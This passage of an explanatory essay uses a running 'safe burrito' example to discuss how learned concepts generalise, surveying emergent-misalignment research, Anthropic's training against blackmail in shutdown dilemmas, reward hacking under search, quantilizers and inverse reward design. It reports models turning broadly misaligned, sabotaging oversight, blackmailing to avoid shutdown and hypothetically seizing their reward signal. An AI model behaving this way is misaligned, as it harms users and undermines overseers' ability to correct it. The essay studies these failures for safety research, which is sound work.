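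In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect with code and eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each of the eight, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made models broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model that had learned to give bad advice about car maintenance. When it was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

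These results are hard to reconcile with the size principle. All of Betley and colleagues' training prompts were about code. If the network treated whole conversations as random draws, that would be overwhelming evidence for a disposition limited to code. More examples should also have made the network generalize more narrowly. But when the researchers held the amount of training constant, models that saw fewer distinct examples were less misaligned. That comparison is an imperfect test because a larger set of examples is also more varied.

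Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell, so fitting the narrow data better didn't make the models generalize more narrowly. They also mention that models trained on insecure code give more code-like answers, even to questions about other things. Training narrowed the form of the responses, as expected from a loss computed on responses, and that form spread to other prompts.

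*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that these rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The effect is also weaker in some realistic settings. When Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

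The conditional loss may explain why the educational prompts made such a difference. Suppose the original model gives a particular insecure response a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 90% after a request for insecure code. Learning to give that response every time would lower the loss by 6.6 bits per example after the ordinary request, but by only 0.15 bits after the request for insecure code. In the second case, training puts little pressure on the model to change its disposition, because the prompt already makes the response likely.

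Engineers can use this deliberately. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes only the supplied tests. In four settings, models learned less of the behaviour and kept most of the desired skills. Prompts that produced more of the behaviour before fine-tuning worked better, as the calculation suggests. In a separate 2025 paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, adding a single instruction to the training data reduced unwanted side effects.

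### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

If the narrow and broad dispositions fit the training data equally well, something else must favour the broad one. To look for it, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, which required adding a penalty for changing its responses to questions on other subjects. They could then compare this model with a broadly misaligned one.

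The broad solution reached a lower loss for the same size of change to the weights, and random disturbances to the weights harmed it less. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule to try to reach a better solution, but none of their runs was clearly less misaligned at a similar loss.

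The rule "bad advice, but only about medicine" has an extra clause, like the rule that excludes botulinum in the burrito problem, and the shorter rule seems easier for the network to learn. The added penalty supplies the missing evidence by testing the model on prompts outside medicine. The engineers don't have to list every harmful thing the model might do, since ordinary questions are enough to show that its behaviour has changed.

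Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the same internal features control misalignment in different contexts, as an expert explains in the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, one of these features responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

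On this account, training strengthens a *persona*, a type of character the model learned from human writing. OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. People who knowingly give dangerous advice about cars are probably more often malicious in general than only about cars. The persona account therefore provides a prior that favours the broad disposition, and the conditional loss leaves that prior in place.

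Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each response. The model wasn't trained on responses written by another misaligned model, so the harmful trait can't have come from them. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Fine-tuning may partly erase a model's earlier safety training, but that can't fully explain the misalignment, since Wang and colleagues saw about as much of it when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

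Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When they instead instructed a model to be evil, its answers did not show this pattern.

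So the behaviour spreads widely but fades with distance. For three of the four datasets, all but insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern. Li and colleagues also rewrote the same content as either advice or code. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average, presumably because the test questions were more like requests for advice.

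These results are good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil character in every context. They don't rule out a persona that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the training data. Nor do they show that the network weighs concepts by size, because many kinds of learner generalise less to cases unlike their training examples. A better test would be to add examples without increasing their variety and check whether the behaviour fades faster as prompts become less like them.

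Good behaviour can also spread from narrow data. OpenAI fine-tuned a model that insecure code had made misaligned on secure code. Its misalignment score fell to zero after 120 examples, although these also covered only code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly rapid recoveries but traces them largely to differences in the length of the training responses. After the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Networks can therefore generalise from a feature of the examples that the teacher never considered.

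### Training that stays too narrow

Anthropic had the opposite problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Each dilemma gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option.

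| Training data | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| A larger set of similar dilemmas with reasoning | about 1% |

Even the larger set, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of dilemmas like those in the tests, reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate audits. A set of 3 million tokens worked better. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on it matched the best test results and also improved behaviour in a broader assessment, although the model never faced the dilemma itself.

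The first result may be weak partly because the good responses were already likely. If a model behaves well 78% of the time and engineers train it on a filtered sample of its own good responses, it can save at most log₂(1/0.78), or 0.36 bits, per response. Kutasov and colleagues emphasise the content of the responses instead. They think explaining why an action is right teaches a model more than showing the action alone. For the advice data, leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution raised misbehaviour to 19%.

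They also think that a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without software tools, but the dilemmas involved agents that used them. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

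In Anthropic's experiments, how broadly the networks generalised depended on what the examples contained as well as how many there were. The networks may therefore not have been following the size principle, though they seemed to be. Those trained on the advice data generalised further, even though its conversations were less like the tests.

Earlier training can also determine how a model generalises. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the developer's description of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their earlier documents covered different descriptions. Because the demonstrations were the same, the difference must have come from those documents, which worked like a prior.

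Training on documents doesn't always have lasting effects. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and in their experiments such improvements survived later reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AI mainly affected behaviour in situations similar to those the documents described. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and they didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

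A network trained on examples of safe burritos could read its goal too narrowly or too broadly. If the engineers want it to learn which item to make, they probably want a narrow reading, and they need to include prompts where it should do something else. If they want it to learn not to poison people, they need a broad reading that also covers soup. A loss computed only on responses to burrito orders gives the network no information about which goal they meant.

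## Acting on a learned concept

A learner that has weighed its candidate concepts correctly still has to act on them. A program that sorts photographs classifies whatever people give it, and most of those photographs are typical. A planner instead searches the concept for the member that takes the fewest resources or the least effort, and that member may be far from typical.

### One harmful option in 10,000

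Suppose that one in 10,000 of the burritos a machine would accept is harmful. If the machine picks an accepted burrito at random, the burrito is safe 99.99% of the time. But if a planner searches 100,000 accepted burritos for the cheapest, it will encounter ten harmful ones on average, and the chance that it encounters none is about 1 in 22,000.

If harm is unrelated to price, the cheapest burrito is still safe 99.99% of the time, however long the search. But if harmful burritos are the cheapest because they contain spoiled meat, the planner will almost always choose one.

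*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned score as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious component. Selecting for a high score can favour outputs that do well only on the spurious component. In one simple example, selection lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the score looked like a good predictor during training.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how longer searches affect accuracy. A small language model from 2024 answered each question many times, a second model scored the answers, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. On school-level maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% when the search covered 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The second model scored typical answers reasonably well, but longer searches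 found more of the unusual answers that it overrated.

### What the learner has to generalise

Yudkowsky hoped that conservative concepts would keep a planner near the middle of what the teacher had approved. But as Arbital acknowledges, a powerful search might find loopholes in the definition of "conservative". Even a simple, narrow concept could contain a few dangerous members, and a planner looking for an extreme case might pick one.

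One suggested fix is to treat an option as exceptional if it is the only member of the narrow concept with the property the planner is searching for. But every option a planner picks is special in at least one way, because the planner picked it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in a comment on Arbital that the machine should make the thing most likely to be a burrito, not the most burrito-like thing. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, a machine that maximises whatever separates the two groups might push freshness far beyond anything normal. A machine that averages over hypotheses might avoid this, because under some hypotheses a burrito can be too fresh. Yudkowsky doubted that this would always work, because the machine might instead find a weird object whose appearance makes people absolutely certain it is a burrito.

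In another comment, Christiano (2016) distinguished two tasks that are easy to confuse:

- The machine has to extend the concept "burrito" from the examples to new cases in the way people intended.
- People have a process they can actually run to identify burritos, and the machine only has to avoid mistakes about what that process would accept, given enough time.

Christiano felt "hopeless" about the first task but thought the second needed no special work on conservative concepts. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a machine that is rewarded for passing that check will learn to make things that are definitely burritos.

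The size principle is meant for the first task. In the second, the machine can get labels for doubtful cases, so the quality of the check matters more and the way the teacher chose the original examples matters less. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the machine seized control of the reward signal, or used poisons that the designers of the check didn't know about. Christiano replied that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the machine. A judge that evaluates about 1% of cases can spend 50 times as many resources on each as the machine does, and it can evaluate the steps of a plan before the machine takes them.

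Checking 1% of cases may be enough for training, but it would miss 99 out of 100 poisoned burritos. A machine that can cause irreversible harm also needs a check whenever it is uncertain, so it must be able to detect its own uncertainty.

### How confident to be

A 95% threshold for acting suits a task in which a wrong action is 19 times as costly as a wrong refusal. When the concept is a range, the interval formula shows how far beyond the examples this lets the machine go. For n random examples that span a range r, a case at distance d outside the range has probability (1 + d/r)^−(n−1). Setting this equal to a threshold t gives

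d/r = t^(−1/(n−1)) − 1.

With five examples and a 95% threshold, the machine can go beyond the highest or lowest example by about 1.3% of the range the examples span. If the concept is a separate range on each of ten measurements, the probabilities multiply, so a case outside the examples' range on all ten can be only about 0.13% beyond it on each.

| Threshold | Five examples, one measurement | Five examples, each of ten measurements | Twenty examples with the same range, one measurement |
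|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 0.26% | 0.56% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.025% | 0.05% |

If the five burritos weigh between 300 and 310 grams, a machine with a 95% threshold will accept no burrito heavier than 310.13 grams.

This strictness can make the machine much less useful. With one measurement, two-thirds of acceptable burritos fall within the range of five random examples. With ten independent measurements, only (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, fall within all ten ranges, so the machine would reject about 98% of the burritos the teacher would accept. The machine may still be able to make one good burrito, unless its equipment produces burritos that differ slightly from the examples in many ways.

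More examples within the same range make the machine even stricter, as the last column shows, but varied examples widen the range. With 20 random examples, 37% of acceptable burritos fall within all ten ranges, and with 99 examples, 82% do.

People draw much looser boundaries when errors have no consequences for them. Tenenbaum showed six people dots on a screen, each representing healthy levels of cholesterol and insulin, and asked them to guess the rectangle the dots came from. Their rectangles extended further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out, and less far when there were more dots. A Bayesian model with a 50% threshold fitted their guesses well.

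The size principle makes it easier to choose a threshold for accepting a case. Some methods for detecting unusual cases estimate how common each kind of case is and reject the rare ones. Tenenbaum points out that these methods need negative examples to set the threshold, which can vary by many orders of magnitude between concepts. Hypothesis averaging gives the probability that a case belongs to the concept, so the designer can set the threshold by weighing the harm of wrongly accepting a case against the harm of wrongly rejecting one.

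A threshold doesn't solve the search problem, though. Even if a learner's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the cases it gives a 95% probability are members, a planner can still choose from the other 5%. An ideal Bayesian learner with the right hypotheses and prior wouldn't have this problem, because its probability for each burrito would already reflect all the information the planner had about it. Real learners are at best calibrated on average, over cases like those they learned from.

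*Conformal prediction* can also become unreliable when a planner searches for unusual options. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%, without assuming anything like strong sampling from a concept. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it to make cautious decisions that neither rule out acting altogether nor chase the highest expected benefit at a significant risk of a bad outcome. But the basic guarantee is an average over cases like those used to set the method's cut-off, and the options a planner finds may not resemble them.

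### Choosing a typical member

The search for a cheap burrito was dangerous because it could turn a rare option into a near certainty. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her proposal, the *quantilizer*, which works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution of actions, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is.
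2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Pick at random from the top 10%, say, instead of taking the best.

Picking at random from the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as probable as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. If one burrito in 10,000 in the base distribution is harmful, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000 when picking from the top 10% and at most 1 in 100 when picking from the top 1%. Picking from the top 0.01% may give no protection, because harmful burritos could fill that whole group. The limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or how closely it correlates with the score.

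Drawing N options and keeping the best has a similar limit, since it makes any option at most N times as probable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses the tradeoff when the options come from a model that imitates people. With a single draw, the system is only as capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world but just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing more options makes both outcomes more likely.

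Quantilizers rely on how common different burritos are rather than on where the concept ends, so they don't need the size principle. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes a machine that learns the distribution of its example burritos and prints a new one drawn from it. The post also considers treating the examples as uniform draws from a simple set of good burritos, as strong sampling would, but rejects that assumption as too strong.

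The machine may be unable to print most of the burritos in the learned distribution. If it draws only from those it can print, and all of them contain dangerous nanomachines, it will certainly print a dangerous one. The post therefore measures the probability that an ordinary draw would be printable. If this is 1 in 8, the restriction can multiply the expected harm by at most eight. But a strict limit on improbability could paralyse the machine, since any new way of making burritos produces ones that were improbable under the old way, even though most of those are harmless.

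Biased examples can cause a different problem. Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, imagines that cosmic rays have raised the level of carbon-14 in every example. By the time the machine makes its own burrito, food has returned to normal, so no ordinary burrito matches the examples. A burrito full of nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon could match them better. A commenter objected that nanomachines would themselves look unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but replied that the carbon-14 level ruled out every ordinary burrito, while the nanomachines weren't ruled out if some of the examples contained bits of metal foil. He admits that the example is contrived, but five burritos from one shop could easily share a more mundane peculiarity.

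The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If a machine picks from the top 10% six times, a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as probable as before. That matters if the actions are harmful in combination, as when individually harmless doses of a toxin add up. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

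### Planning for a mistaken goal

A machine can also plan cautiously because it may have misunderstood the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will travel over dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and when the robot later encounters some, it drives in.

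Their method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, taking into account the places she designed it for. None of those places had lava, so a reward function that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore has no reason to trust the value Alice's function gives to lava. It samples many reward functions that Alice might have meant and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them.

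Averaging the sampled functions wouldn't have the same effect, because planning on an average ignores how much the functions disagree. If half score lava as very good and half as very bad, the average scores it as neutral. In simulations, a robot using worst-case planning avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on raw sensor readings. The method worked less well when the robot first sorted everything it saw into dirt, grass or target.

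The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The designers also have to choose what the robot compares each route with. If they compare routes with staying put, the robot will stay put whenever it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing routes with typical behaviour in training, probably because their training and test maps were similar.

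Later methods keep the idea but measure uncertainty differently. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot can take a short cut across a tile of unknown value or go round it. The average estimated value is 8.0 for the short cut and 5.2 for the way round. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the short cut's value to 2.7, so the robot goes round.

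*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that plans for the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the one the designers wrote. The correlation covers only situations that an existing way of acting reaches. In other situations, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad, so the plan should avoid them. In simulations that included traffic control and pandemic policy, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier method. To avoid excessive caution, a second version considers only rewards built from known features, but it loses some of its advantage when the true reward depends on other features. The program may also fail to detect that a rare situation is new.

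Yu and colleagues applied the same principle to their language model. They trained a network to predict the scoring model's internal activity on typical answers, and lowered an answer's score when the prediction was poor. With 512 answers to choose from, this penalty raised accuracy on the maths problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the harder reasoning tasks, choosing answers by the score and penalty combined gave 11.0% accuracy, while ignoring the scoring model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. When a score is unreliable, a planner may do better not to search for high scores at all.

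None of these methods uses the size principle. Inverse reward design starts by treating reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in training as equally likely, which is closer to weak sampling. Worst-case planning needs only one plausible hypothesis that forbids an action to rule it out, but the machine has to consider that hypothesis. If the prior odds against the toxin clause are a million to one, a few thousand sampled concepts will probably not include it. The size principle could then help by raising the clause's probability, but only if the clause makes the concept much smaller.

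### Limiting the means

A machine can do harm while making an ordinary burrito. *Conservative planning* extends the preference for familiar things to the steps of a plan. In Arbital's example, a conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them instead of building nanomachines to assemble a burrito. Similarly, if people in a video game move a box by walking, a conservative planner that can fly will still carry the box along the ground.

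In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to care about the means an agent uses. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained network will probably just fall over, because doing more harm would require competence. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can make the outcome both safe and valuable.

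Familiar methods aren't always good ones. Arbital notes that if the goal is to make people smile, a conservative planner might give them heroin, an existing drug with a known effect. Conservative planning also gives up better methods that nobody has tried. Christiano objected that a conservative machine would be at a significant disadvantage against one without such limits.

A machine could judge each step without the size principle, by using any reliable measure of how unusual the step is compared with steps that people have approved before. It could also apply the size principle to a concept such as "acceptable ways to make a burrito", but it would need examples of people cooking, because it could learn little about how to make a burrito from five finished ones.

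### Asking about doubtful cases

If the only good plan contains an unusual step, the machine can show that step to a person before taking it. It can also ask what the goal is. Arbital gives the example of photographs in which all the camouflaged tanks happen to appear on sunny days. "Bright pictures" is the simplest concept that fits, but the machine should notice that "tanks" also fits and ask which one the person meant.

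A machine can use any measure of uncertainty to decide when to ask, as long as the measure is high in the right cases. The size principle can help by making some doubtful cases more probable than others, but a machine that keeps a version space can ask just as well. However, it can't ask about a distinction it doesn't represent.

The main drawback of asking questions is that it takes people's time. With five examples and ten measurements, the machine in the earlier calculation would have to ask about 98% of acceptable burritos. Some questions are much more informative than others. Ten questions are enough to identify one of 1,000 candidate concepts if each answer rules out half of those remaining, but asking about 1,000 toxins one at a time takes 1,000 questions.

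Unlabelled data can reduce the number of questions a machine needs to ask. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong describes a machine that learns from pictures of two identical digits, one above the other. Every curve of either digit could be the basis for classification, so there are hundreds of possible features. Once the machine sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits vary separately, and a person only has to say which one matters. Armstrong's group built a test in which a program generates several candidate goals when features vary separately like this. A machine that knows about food poisoning could similarly ask whether the goal is a burrito that looks safe or one that is safe.

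When the machine asks a person for approval, it has to include the relevant facts. A person who sees only a picture of a burrito containing botulinum will probably approve it, so the machine has to mention the toxin. Feedback can also correct a goal that is already partly right. In several simulations, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that repairing a flawed reward function took less data than learning one from scratch.

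### Negative examples near the boundary

A negative example narrows the concept most when it lies just outside the boundary. The table shows how one unhealthy reading changes the probability that 210 is healthy in the earlier cholesterol example, which had four healthy readings from 180 to 200.

| Evidence | Probability that 210 is healthy, with the size principle | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four healthy readings | 30% | 61% |
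| The same, and 240 is unhealthy | 27% | 54% |
| The same, and 212 is unhealthy | 7% | 13% |

With or without the size principle, a negative example is far more informative when it closely resembles a positive one. In the burrito problem, the best negative example is a burrito that matches a good one except for the toxin. It gives the machine a reason to exclude that toxin, even if poisoned burritos are so rare that excluding them barely changes the concept's size.

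Teachers can supply only the negative examples they can think of and obtain. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagines a machine that has seen millions of good and bad burritos, all of kinds that people already know how to make. A burrito with a self-replicating nanobot inside would otherwise match the good ones, and no bad one would contain a nanobot, so a machine that only compares it with the examples would group it with the good ones.

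The planner can help find the missing examples. Before it is allowed to make anything, it can search for the burritos that score highest under the current concept, and people can label the harmful ones as negative. These burritos are the kind the planner would choose, so each label can prevent a likely mistake. But people still have to recognise the harm, and a stronger planner may later find options that the first search missed.
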